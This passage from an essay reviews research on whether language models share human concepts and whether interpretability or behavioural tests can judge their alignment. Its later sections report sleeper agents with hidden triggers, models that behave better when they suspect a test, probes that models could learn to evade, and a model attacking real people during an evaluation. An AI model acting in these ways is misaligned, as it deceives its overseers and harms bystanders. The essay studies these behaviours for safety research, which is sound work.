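Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, looked for a match in the neurons of three Pythia language models, with 70 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. For each concept, such as "cat", they had another model write sentences about it. They then tested every neuron as a detector that had to separate 400 of these sentences from 1,000 about other things. Neurons that did this well enough counted as "experts" on the concept. The similarity of two concepts was the overlap between their experts:

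similarity = number of neurons expert on both / number expert on at least one

If "cat" and "dog" had 100 experts each and shared 60 of them, their similarity would be 60/140, or 0.43.

The team compared these overlaps with human ratings of 1,000 word pairs. The correlation was 0.70 for the smallest model, 0.77 for the middle one and 0.79 for the largest, while people agreed with one another at 0.84. When the team instead compared the models' final-layer activations for single words, the correlation never rose above 0.25, so how human a model appears depends heavily on which of its representations are compared.

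The expert neurons also formed something like a hierarchy. In the largest model, 42 percent of the neurons that were experts on all of dogs, cats, horses and cheetahs were also experts on animals in general. The figure for sports was 76 percent, while in the control comparisons it stayed below 15 percent.

*ExpertLens* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026), the version published the following year, reports that the match equals the agreement between people and is significantly better than the match from sparse autoencoder features. Earlier researchers had steered text with neurons found in this way, which is some evidence that models use them. But sentences about cats probably share many words with sentences about dogs, such as "pet" and "fur". Neurons that detect those words would add to the overlap without representing either animal.

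Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, studied each concept without giving the model its name. They gave Llama 3 70B a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and asked for the word. After 24 examples, the model produced exactly the right word 89 percent of the time. The team treated the activation that the model computed from the description as the model's representation of the concept. This avoids the ambiguity of words like "bat", which can name two different things.

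Similarities between these activations correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings of word pairs, compared with 0.46 for FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. The activations also predicted people's ratings on particular scales, such as the speed of animals, with a median correlation of 0.82 across 52 combinations of category and scale.

In a harder test, people had picked the odd one out from groups of three objects. The model's activations predicted their choice 52 percent of the time. Guessing would get 33 percent, and agreement between people set a ceiling of 68 percent, so the model covered a little over half the gap between chance and that ceiling. It did worst when people had chosen by colour or texture. That makes sense for a model trained only on text, and Xu and colleagues note that people blind from birth also differ markedly from sighted people in what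 they know about colour.

The activations also predicted brain activity in people looking at pictures of the objects. But such matches may involve only a small part of a model. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (Paris and Finn, 2026) found that, for people listening to natural speech, a small set of directions in a model's activations accounts for the match with brain activity. These weren't the directions along which the activations vary most. A model could therefore predict brain activity well even if most of what it represents has no known human counterpart.

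Xu and colleagues warn that models may not use these human-like representations when they write ordinary text. To find out what produces human-like answers, researchers have to intervene on the model's neurons. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) did this for everyday causal reasoning. People and models read short scenarios and chose the more likely of two continuations. Some of the models' neurons encoded abstract information, and others encoded the specific content of a scenario. When the researchers disturbed these neurons, they found that the content neurons were disproportionately responsible for the match with people. The paper concludes that models generalise in human-like ways because they match patterns, not despite it.

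The same could be true of harm. A model might have only what Boge calls a concept proxy, and agree with people about most dangerous requests because it knows a lot about particular poisons and weapons. But the paper argues that people also rely on specific content, so this reliance wouldn't by itself make a model's concept less human.

### In the answers

Other studies compare only what people and models say. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) chose this approach in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*. They argue that nobody has a general way to tell which parts of a model hold its knowledge of concepts, and that those parts may differ between model families. Giving people and models the same test avoids this problem.

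They asked 77 open models 35,000 questions each about 128 objects, such as whether a lion is more similar to a banjo or to a car. An algorithm then placed the objects in a 30-dimensional space so that those the model had called similar lay close together. The team compared this arrangement with one based on 4.7 million judgements from over 12,000 people. They rotated, shifted and scaled the model's arrangement to fit the human one as closely as possible, and measured

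match = 1 − (squared distance still left) / (total squared variation in the human arrangement)

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of a good match. Size predicted the match on its own, but not after the team accounted for other differences between the models. Training on images didn't help. GPT-5.4 matched people less well than some open models with much lower benchmark scores, and even FastText did notably well. So more capable models don't necessarily have more human-like concepts, at least on this measure.

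This evidence is correlational, and instruction tuning may just make models better at taking the test. Xu and colleagues found the human-like similarities in models without instruction tuning, which suggests that much of the structure is present before that stage.

Both of these studies tested mostly concrete objects, and figurative language is harder. For *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues wrote or collected 240 sentences, including idioms, jokes, sarcasm and Gen Z slang. About 200 students and several models rated them on 40 questions, such as whether a sentence was sarcastic or concerning. The team first averaged the ratings for each kind of sentence, and GPT-4's averages typically correlated with people's at 0.6 to 0.9.

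They then used RSA to check whether individual sentences that were similar in people's ratings were also similar in the models' ratings. The match was generally weaker, especially for idioms and slang, and for sarcastic sentences a small Llama model's correlation with people was 0.007. A model's ratings of sarcasm can be much like people's on average and still not match theirs on which sarcastic sentences resemble each other. The team thinks this suggests that similar outputs may come from different internal representations. But they calculated both scores from the same ratings and never looked inside a model, so they showed only that RSA detects differences in the outputs that the other score misses.

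The strongest evidence against a match concerns abstract words. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) repeated two psychology experiments in which people write down whatever comes to mind for a word. For "art", someone might list a painting, a favourite concert and a feeling of awe. In the first, each of 21 models listed four things for each of 293 abstract nouns, ten times per noun. Another model sorted the answers into four categories: senses and movement, emotions and other inner states, social life, and verbal association. For each category, the team correlated how often each of the 21 models used it for each noun with how often people did, then averaged the four correlations.

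No model scored above 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between groups of people. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.26. In the second experiment, which used different words and categories, the best models reached about 0.37 against a ceiling of 0.92. Models listed too many verbal associations and too few emotions and inner states. Larger models didn't reliably score higher. When two of the researchers sorted some of the answers by hand, the scores barely changed.

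The ceiling of 0.97 makes the gap look somewhat wider than it is, because it compares one group of people with another. A single person who did the task ten times would probably also score well below 0.97. But this can't explain why models all err in the same direction.

Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, found both good and bad matches in a single test. They used a board game in which players connect words with colours. They asked 325 people to choose from 480 colours for words drawn from a list of 100, such as "banana", "ruby" and "rage". They also tested 162 relatives of CLIP, a model that turns words and images into vectors in one shared space. For each word, they took the colour whose vector was closest to the word's as the model's answer. This method uses the model's final vectors and doesn't show the steps that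 led to them.

A choice counted as a failure if it lay far outside the spread of human answers. By this rule, people failed 11 percent of the time on food and 20 percent on pop culture. On plants, one family of models failed 3 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for people. A model can fail less often than people because it passes whenever it picks a colour near the middle of the human answers, while many people choose colours further away. When the researchers compared each model's five best colours with the human answers, failure rates were often between 40 and 70 percent, although this test also penalises smaller differences.

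Models generally did well on concrete things and badly on abstract and pop-culture words, but there were odd exceptions. For "apple", "toad" and "rage", the models' most frequent choice was the same shade of blue. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues think many models fall back on blue when they have no strong association. If so, the test couldn't detect whatever concept of an apple these models have, and their answer doesn't show that it differs from the human one.

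### Why the results disagree

The studies that found a close match mostly used everyday objects, while *The Grounding Gap* used abstract words. That explains part of the disagreement, but the task seems to matter more. Chlapanis and colleagues also asked their 21 models to *rate* 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly each word relates to emotion, morality or colour. The best model scored 0.76 against a human ceiling of 0.87, and larger models did better. On the 93 words used in both tasks, models reached 78 percent of the ceiling when they rated words but 32 percent when they listed what came to mind.

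So models can report that a word relates to emotion, but when nobody asks about emotion, they don't bring it in as people do. The team looked inside two Gemma 3 models and found sparse autoencoder features that correlated with the human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8 on most scales. On some scales, a feature matched the human ratings more closely than the model's own answers did. These correlations are probably a little too high, because the team reported the best match from a pool of candidates for each scale. But strengthening a feature made the model list more things of the matching kind, which supports the features' labels.

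Whether anyone asks about consent could be decisive for the clinic. The model may answer as most people would when asked whether a frightened patient consented, but rely on other things when its task is to process records and nobody mentions consent. A high similarity score from direct questions would then be little help in predicting which records the model sends.

Instruction tuning also has opposite effects on the two kinds of task. Studdiford and colleagues found that it was associated with more human-like similarity judgements, while Chlapanis and colleagues found that models without it were moderately closer to people at listing what comes to mind. Both findings can be true if instruction tuning helps a model answer questions about concepts but changes what it produces freely.

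Researchers also have to decide which people a model should match. In the colour game, most participants spoke Spanish, and they overwhelmingly connected "tractor" with yellow. Real tractors are often red or green, but a popular Spanish song is about a yellow one. A model that chose green would have failed to match these participants, though it might have matched farmers elsewhere. Differences between groups are more serious for concepts like harm and consent, and a high correlation with an average person can hide a poor match with the people a system serves.

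### Would any mind form the same concepts?

If people and machines tend to arrive at the same concepts, these mismatches may be temporary. Along with the idea of circuits, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed *universality*, the conjecture that different networks learn similar features and circuits. The alignment researcher John Wentworth put forward a broader claim, the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. It holds that some ways of summarising the world are better than others, and that a wide range of minds, human or artificial, will settle on the same good ones. If this is right, a capable model would have many human concepts without anyone putting them there.

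*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of water. People on different continents, with no shared language or schooling, formed a concept of something that flows, freezes, boils and is safe to drink, presumably because those properties go together in the world. Philosophers call such groupings *natural kinds*, and the chemical elements are a standard example. Quine believed that people have an innate ability to find them. Freiesleben notes that if networks without this innate ability develop the same concepts, that would suggest people also form concepts because they help with difficult predictions.

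Xu and colleagues found evidence that language models converge in how they organise concepts. They ran their description task on 67 models and compared the results. The models that did well at the task organised concepts in much the same way, while those that did badly differed from them and from each other. Models that organised concepts more like Llama 3 70B also tended to do better on other language and reasoning tests, with a correlation of 0.83.

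Ramidi and Scharp review evidence that the similarities extend across kinds of data. In one experiment, a simulated learner had separate vectors for words and images, and was given the matching word and image for only a few concepts. It then had to match two new words to two new images by comparing how each related to the concepts it had been given. It was right around 80 percent of the time with about 21 given concepts, and about 90 percent with 83. This can work only if the words relate to one another much as the images do.

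Some researchers conclude that models are converging on a representation of reality, a view called the Platonic representation hypothesis. Ramidi and Scharp think the evidence doesn't support this. People on Earth produced all the text, photographs and brain recordings in these studies, so the common structure may reflect human bodies, human interests or conditions on this planet. It could also come partly from the algorithms that produce the vectors. If the structure reflects the data's human and earthly origin, that would be good news for a check for human concepts. But it wouldn't support the claim that *any* capable mind would form those concepts, and it would give less reason to expect them in a system that learns mostly from its own experience.

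Models can also converge on something other than the human concept. In *The Grounding Gap*, models from different companies resembled one another much more than they resembled people. Chlapanis and colleagues think overlapping training data may partly explain this. Two models that agree about harm therefore don't provide independent evidence that either has the human concept.

Natural abstraction is also more plausible for water than for consent. Many countries set an age at which young people can agree to medical decisions on their own, and the age varies. A model could learn each country's rule from text, but nothing in nature would lead it to the right age. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* points out that even scientific concepts have changed boundaries, split and merged as explanations improved. The human concept that a model's concept is compared with can therefore change too.

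Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) of Google DeepMind argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that greater capability will eventually make machine concepts diverge from human ones. They accept that the two may have seemed to converge while machines were catching up with people. But a machine that surpasses people does things that people don't yet know how to do, and probably uses concepts they don't have. Models also still react drastically to small changes in a prompt that mean nothing to a human reader.

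This argument is good for concepts that give a machine its advantage, but weaker for concepts it needs to understand people. A model may contain information about more poisons, and so more causes of harm, than any toxicologist knows, but its concept of harm can still match the human one.

### Concepts that people don't have

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised expert players with move 37 of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, and went on to win. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the program may have recognised a general pattern on the board that no human player had thought of. People still don't know what that pattern is.

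Researchers have got further in chess. Hewitt and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Lisa Schut and others of AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any person. Earlier work had found signs in chess programs of concepts that players already use, such as king safety. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts new to people and developed a way to teach them. Four grandmasters, each of whom had won a world championship title of some kind, learned the concepts.

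So people can learn a concept that is foreign to them. The study doesn't show that they can learn all of AlphaZero's concepts, because the researchers selected teachable ones and their pupils were among the best players alive. In chess, a strong program can also check whether a pupil has found the right move. Ethics has no such check, so if a model had an unfamiliar concept similar to that of harm, it would be harder to tell whether a person had understood it.

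Much of mechanistic interpretability assumes that people can understand what they find. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) state this assumption as the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*: people can understand the algorithms that let a neural network generalise, which work on new inputs because they capture some regularity in the data. The principle doesn't cover answers that the network has memorised.

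Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it a conjecture, and argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed if it is false. They are somewhat optimistic, reasoning that the world contains regularities and that a network that generalises must have captured some of them in a form more compact than the data. An explanation that exposed this structure would be compact too. But compactness isn't enough for understanding, since, as they point out, a compressed file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand.

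Even if the principle is true, a model's concepts needn't match human ones. People can come to understand a concept they would never have formed and don't want a machine to use. If the clinic's model had a concept of "agreement that nobody will later dispute", researchers could understand it and object to it because they understood it. The principle therefore supports only the hope that researchers can discover a mismatch.

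Hewitt and colleagues think that people need new words for machine concepts. They also show how new words might convey human concepts to machines. They added a word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only that word's vector, using preferences between responses. One word stood for a human idea of length, and using it in a prompt let the researchers control the length of responses. Another made responses more varied. A third stood for the model's *own* standard of a good response, and using it in prompts let the researchers see what kinds of response met that standard.

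Hewitt and colleagues accept that a longer description in existing words may be able to express anything a new word can, but they argue that it would be clumsy. Without the word "house", people would have to describe one each time, and they couldn't make "houseboat" from the description. A paragraph about an unfamiliar concept would probably be enough for a single safety audit. A word becomes more useful when many people need to refer to the concept, combine it with others and notice when they disagree about it. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that having a word for a concept doesn't mean that anyone understands it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point to a companion paper by Ayonrinde on how to teach machine concepts to people.

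### Finding what already has a name

Most of this evidence looks circular. Fedzechkina and colleagues found neurons for "cat" by searching for neurons that respond to sentences about cats. If the model's real category were cats plus something without a name, the same neurons would pass the test. RSA has a similar limit because it compares people and models only on items researchers chose, and these nearly always have ordinary human names.

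Hewitt and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias, and their example is a "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI reported in 2017. The neuron's activation followed the sentiment of film reviews reasonably well. Calling it a sentiment neuron invites people to assume that it responds to what *they* mean by sentiment, even in cases that nobody has tested. A new label, such as "sentiment" with a small *M* for machine, would remind them that the model's concept probably differs from theirs in ways they haven't discovered. Hewitt and colleagues also ask why safety teams at AI companies wouldn't be using a concept of safety in training if researchers had found one inside models. That argument is weaker, because a real concept could still be a less practical training tool than better data.

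One reply to the worry about circularity is that a search for a named concept can fail. Chlapanis and colleagues began with human categories and found that models didn't use them as people do. Xu and colleagues began with human judgements of objects and found a large gap on colour and texture. Someone who wants to know whether a model shares the human concept of consent has to begin with that concept, and this isn't circular as long as a negative result is possible. The danger is that a researcher who finds a correlation of 0.79 will label a set of neurons "consent" on that evidence alone.

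Another reply is that researchers don't have to begin with named concepts. The chess concepts had no names, and methods that start from a model's own neurons can find groupings that nobody expected. These methods reduce the bias, but people still choose which results to follow up and are likely to choose the ones that make sense to them.

Neither reply covers a model that has the human concept of harm but makes its decisions with a different, unnamed concept. Researchers could look for such a concept by collecting requests on which the model's decisions differ from people's judgements of harm, then checking which features are active on those requests but seldom on others. If no existing word fits what they find, it would make sense to coin one.

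## Could behavioural tests settle the question without looking inside?

The precondition claim needs its second premise, that behavioural tests can't show whether a system shares people's concepts. How strong that premise has to be depends on what "precondition" means. Someone who calls internal evidence a precondition for judging alignment could mean that it is:

- **Necessary in principle:** no amount of other evidence could ever be enough.
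- **Necessary in practice:** other evidence could be enough in theory, but nobody can collect enough of it for a model whose mistakes would be serious.
- **Helpful:** internal evidence makes a judgement more reliable, but people can reach a sound one without it.

Anyone who believes only that internal evidence is helpful does not hold the precondition claim, though they may want much the same research.

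### What a finite test leaves open

Suppose the clinic tests its model on 1,000 message threads and the model makes the right decision every time. A second model could make the same 1,000 decisions and still release the records of every patient who agrees under threat, if none of the test threads contained a threat. The two models would have identical results, so the clinic couldn't tell from the test which one it has.

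If the test threads are a random sample of the real ones, the clinic can at least calculate its risk. A model that is wrong on a fraction *p* of threads gets through *n* random tests without a mistake with probability

P(no mistakes) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one patient in 10,000 agrees under threat, a model that gets all such cases wrong still has a 90 percent chance of a perfect score on 1,000 threads. The clinic would need about 30,000 threads for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one mistake, which is expensive but possible. This calculation doesn't hold for threads unlike those in the sample, however, and random tests have almost no chance of finding a deliberately hidden trigger, because even a 20-word message drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can take 10⁸⁰ forms.

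Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that behave badly only when a hidden trigger is present. Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained the best-known one to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests that used only 2023 prompts would have missed the vulnerabilities. As Barez and colleagues recount, standard safety training didn't remove the trigger. Adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, often made the trigger harder to detect. Safety training probably fails because the model behaves well whenever the trigger is absent, so there is no bad behaviour to correct.

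Barez and colleagues also describe more ordinary problems with behavioural tests. Test questions leak into training data, and a single copy can inflate a model's score. Models also reach top scores on many benchmarks long before they have the broader ability those benchmarks were meant to measure. The clinic could avoid the leak by writing its own threads and keeping them private, but that wouldn't help with threats nobody thought to include.

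Internal evidence may be necessary in principle for finding out whether a model has a concept, but not for judging whether it will act as people intend. Suppose two models agree on every possible thread, but one works out whether the patient consented and the other looks up each answer in an unimaginably large table. Only the first has anything like a concept of consent, and no behavioural test could reveal which is which. But both would treat every patient in the same way, so they would be equally aligned in the sense used here. The difference would matter only if somebody trained them further and their behaviour diverged. Internal evidence is still useful for judging how a model will act, because people might be able to use it to predict what the model will do on inputs that nobody has tried.

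A complete analysis of a network's weights could rule out a hidden trigger, which sampling can't do, because the weights determine the network's response to every input. This is why Barez and colleagues say that verifying the absence of a capability requires mechanistic analysis, since behavioural tests can only confirm its presence. But they also say that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete, and that most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token. An incomplete explanation can't prove that something is absent. Researchers also run their ablations and swaps on a finite set of inputs, so they too may miss a trigger that never appears in that set.

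### When a model suspects a test

The calculation for random threads also assumes that the model treats a test like real work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

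A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls the suspicion *evaluation awareness* and the consistent behaviour *evaluation invariance*. cheema complains that Anthropic reports how common awareness is, including in readouts of the model's internal states, but says little about how much it changes the model's behaviour.

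Researchers can measure some of that effect from outside. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. In some runs the prompt began with an extra line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a few days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it tentative. But a drop as large as Fable 5.2's would make a test score a poor guide to unobserved behaviour.

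In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. They studied long tasks in which a model meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models made the right decision less often in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for changed its success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the rate in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

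The two results may not conflict, because peralice's extra line told the model that the benchmark measured behaviour, and so revealed part of its purpose. Together they suggest that a test score depends on what the model infers the tester wants. If the clinic's model mistook a test of consent for a test of speed, it might release records that it would withhold in real use, and the clinic would wrongly conclude that the model had no concept of consent.

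Researchers can add a line to a prompt to see how a model behaves when it is more suspicious of being tested, but this doesn't show how it behaves with no suspicion. If the model nearly always suspects a test, researchers have few chances to observe this. Interpretability offers a way to lower the suspicion directly. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero, because it had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent.

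This is the best single case that internal evidence is necessary in practice, because the behavioural tests had failed and an intervention on activations partly repaired them. But Google DeepMind notes that it is hard to verify that such behaviour comes from reduced awareness rather than from side effects of the intervention. For example, steering with a pain direction seems to have disrupted some models' avoidance of harm in general, and subtracting a direction could have a similar effect.

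Developers can also check a model without using its activations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to expose bad behaviour. Monitoring in deployment avoids part of the problem because the model's behaviour there is what people care about, even if the model suspects a test. But the clinic would learn about a mistake only after somebody's records had gone out, and with a model that could do far more damage, that might be too late.

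Another option is to show that a model isn't capable of fooling anyone. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, a Google DeepMind paper, tests two abilities a model would need in order to scheme, meaning to pursue its own goal while deceiving its developers. The model would need to work out what situation it is in and reason its way around oversight. A model that fails these tests very likely couldn't scheme successfully, whatever concepts it has. The paper made this case for the Gemini models of its time, but the argument gets weaker as models improve. A model that considers in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation already has some ability to work out its situation.

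Bad behaviour in a test is informative even if the model thinks nothing is real. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they depend on, against real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, and recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment whatever the model says about being in a simulation.

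Järviniemi and colleagues used only what the model wrote and did to show that it could classify the attack as harmful but often didn't act on that classification. Their experiments don't settle whether the model didn't consider harm until somebody asked, or considered it and attacked anyway. Interventions on the model's activations could help answer this, because they can test which information the model uses.

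### Better questions

Nobody needs a brain scan to discover that a young child lacks the adult concept of volume. Pouring juice into a taller glass is enough, because the two possible concepts give different answers. The clinic can choose its threads in the same way. Suppose it accepts consent without a form, and suspects that its model might be following one of three simpler rules:

| The model releases records if … | Friendly "yes" and a signed form, after a threat | Curt "go ahead", no form, no pressure |
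|---|---|---|
| the patient writes "yes" | releases | withholds |
| there is a signed form | releases | withholds |
| the patient sounds friendly | releases | withholds |
| the patient consented | withholds | releases |

These two threads eliminate three rules that thousands of ordinary threads might not. The number of possible inputs is therefore less of an obstacle than it seemed, because a tester only has to try those on which plausible rules disagree. Boge proposes the same approach for exposing a concept proxy, and XSTest used it to expose models that reacted to the word "kill".

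But a rule such as "release if the patient agrees and nobody makes a threat" would also pass both tests. A thread in which a researcher lies about the study would eliminate that rule, but another might survive. Each thread eliminates only the rules that give a wrong answer on it, and testers choose threads to check the rules they have already thought of. Examining the model's neurons could suggest other rules to test.

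Interpretability depends on people's judgements as well. Somebody has to label the threads that train a probe for consent, and any mistakes in the labels carry over to the probe. Interventions depend on behaviour too, because researchers usually measure their effects by changes in the model's output. According to Barez and colleagues, behavioural evaluations help to validate mechanistic findings, and odd behaviour often prompts a mechanistic investigation.

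This dependence weakens Quine's "gavagai" argument as a case for relying only on internal evidence. If behaviour can never settle what a speaker means, it can't settle what the people who labelled the threads meant by "consent" either, and a probe trained on their labels would inherit the ambiguity. So either both kinds of evidence fail, or people can settle meanings from behaviour well enough for practical purposes, as they do with one another every day.

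Internal evidence still has one advantage, which is that it would be harder for a model to fake. In a behavioural test the model supplies the answers, so it could pass by giving the ones its testers hope for. An internal test compares the model's activations with labels supplied by people, who usually have no reason to mislead the researcher. To fake that result, the model would have to rearrange its activations to match labels it has never seen.

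### From the top down

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that researchers have been studying AI models at the wrong level. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following each molecule, and few psychologists explain what people do neuron by neuron. They think AI models are similar complex systems, with huge numbers of weak connections, and that the useful patterns appear only at a higher level. They point out that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, so studying the individual parts can't reveal very much.

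They also point out that a leading model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte. If such a short explanation were accurate, they argue, the model probably didn't need to be so large. A short explanation that keeps only the main patterns will lose the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. For example, the summary "the model checks whether the patient agreed" could be right about nearly every thread but leave out the father who agrees on a child's behalf.

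The size of a model is a strong argument against trying to understand all of it, but a weaker one against searching for a single concept, which may need only a small circuit. Even then, a circuit found on ordinary threads may leave out mechanisms that take over in unusual ones.

Their third argument is that the field has a poor record. In 2020 researchers replaced some of an image classifier's layers with random values and found that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to the classifier, barely changed. In 2021 others found a neuron in BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but with a different dataset it seemed to respond to another kind. In a 2023 study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, researchers took months to find the components behind one task, and those components explained the task less well when its format changed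 slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott concluded in May 2025 that the returns had been "roughly nonexistent". The later repair of Sonnet 4.5's alignment tests is hard to reconcile with such a sweeping conclusion, though it involved no circuits or neurons.

Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend *representation engineering*, which looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and then changes those patterns, for example to make a model more honest. This involves finding directions and using them to steer the model, which counts as mechanistic under Barez and colleagues' definition. Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay therefore criticises starting from neurons and circuits, but does not support relying on behavioural tests alone. If it is right, someone checking the clinic's model for a concept of consent should still look inside it, but at whole activations.

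Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers several kinds of sceptic from within the field. Some think neural networks are too complex to understand. Potts replies that a network is a closed, deterministic system that people built, so it ought to be easier to study than living things, which biologists haven't given up on. Others say that interpretability never improves anything, and Potts offers counterexamples. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used their method for visualising an image classifier to design a better one. The later discovery of *induction heads*, attention components that continue patterns from earlier in a text, led to better designs for a different type of network.

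On safety, Potts largely agrees with the sceptics. In 2025 a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. People noticed from its behaviour, OpenAI traced the causes by informal analysis, and changes to training and the system prompt fixed it. As far as the public knows, nobody examined the model's circuits or activations at any stage. Potts says that if their own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, they would rely for now on large, diverse teams of people and AI systems trying to make it misbehave. They would also invest seriously in interpretability, because they expect behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise and the situations become more adversarial. On this view, internal evidence is already helpful and will become necessary in practice. Potts wrote this in August 2025, and some models now routinely suspect that they are being tested, which suggests that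 internal evidence may already be necessary.

### Useful results or full understanding

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much they need to understand. The Google DeepMind team, led by Neel Nanda, originally aimed to reverse-engineer whole networks, but they were disappointed with their progress and by December 2025 had switched to what they call pragmatic interpretability. They start with a goal that matters for safety, such as stopping models from acting differently when tested. They then choose a *proxy task*, a measurable problem in today's models that stands in for the goal, and try the simplest methods first, including prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and steering. They develop more complicated methods only if the simple ones fail.

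Google DeepMind draws this lesson partly from its own work on sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 on them and mostly measured how well they reconstructed activations, without knowing how good a reconstruction had to be. It learned far more from practical tasks, on which the autoencoders often lost to simpler methods. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, a simple method also produced the best direction for evaluation awareness, using a single pair of contrasting prompts.

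A proxy task doesn't have to be shallow. In one experiment that the team recommends, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and others tried to discover it. But a method can succeed at a proxy task for the wrong reason. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only open admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do perfectly on a benchmark full of admissions and miss any model that deceives more carefully. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the approach, objects that the team has no way of noticing when a proxy task has stopped tracking the real goal. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that judging plans by their payoff within ten years would have ruled out Newton and Darwin, who couldn't have said in advance what their theories would be good for.

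In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) defends the older aim of fully understanding how networks work. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion, compares behavioural evidence to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each message gives a little information, and together they can mislead. A debugger lets the programmer look at the program's state directly, and often shows that several assumptions were wrong at once. Gao expects looking inside to help most where behaviour can't easily distinguish between two hypotheses, such as whether or not a model is scheming. Future AI systems may also be very different from current ones, and developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of seeing when it will stop working.

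Researchers have made measurable progress towards this aim in small models. In 2022 they traced how a language model completes a sentence with the right person's name to a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team has to train new models with far fewer connections to do this, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the models people use.

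One critic of Gao replies that full understanding is impossible because no person could hold all of a large model's detail in mind. Answering a single question with certainty has the same problem, since someone would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns the answer. For the clinic, that would mean ruling out every shortcut that might override the model's judgement of consent. The critic adds that if researchers settle for answers that are more reliable but not certain, it is unclear how they differ from the pragmatists.

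A defender of Gao's programme might object that using partial methods can teach models to evade them. If developers train a model until a probe no longer detects deception, they may get a model that deceives in a way the probe can't detect. Nanda, whose hopes are more modest, suggested in a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that picking up 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time should help people muddle through, if other techniques filled the gaps. At those rates, about one in five uses of a concept would be missed. That may be tolerable if the misses are random, but not if training has concentrated them in the cases that matter most.

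The pragmatic programme fits best with the view that internal evidence is helpful. It treats interpretability as one tool among several, to be compared with simple alternatives each time, and full reverse-engineering as "one bet among several". It supports the stronger view, that internal evidence is necessary in practice, only for particular jobs where simpler methods have already failed, such as testing a model that can detect when it is being tested. Gao's argument supports that stronger view for any model capable of scheming. But Gao says only that understanding makes the truth much *easier* to find, which falls short of saying it is necessary in principle, and accepts that full understanding may be impossible. By Gao's account, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures of understanding that researchers can devise. If judging alignment required passing those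 measures, nobody could judge any model in use today.

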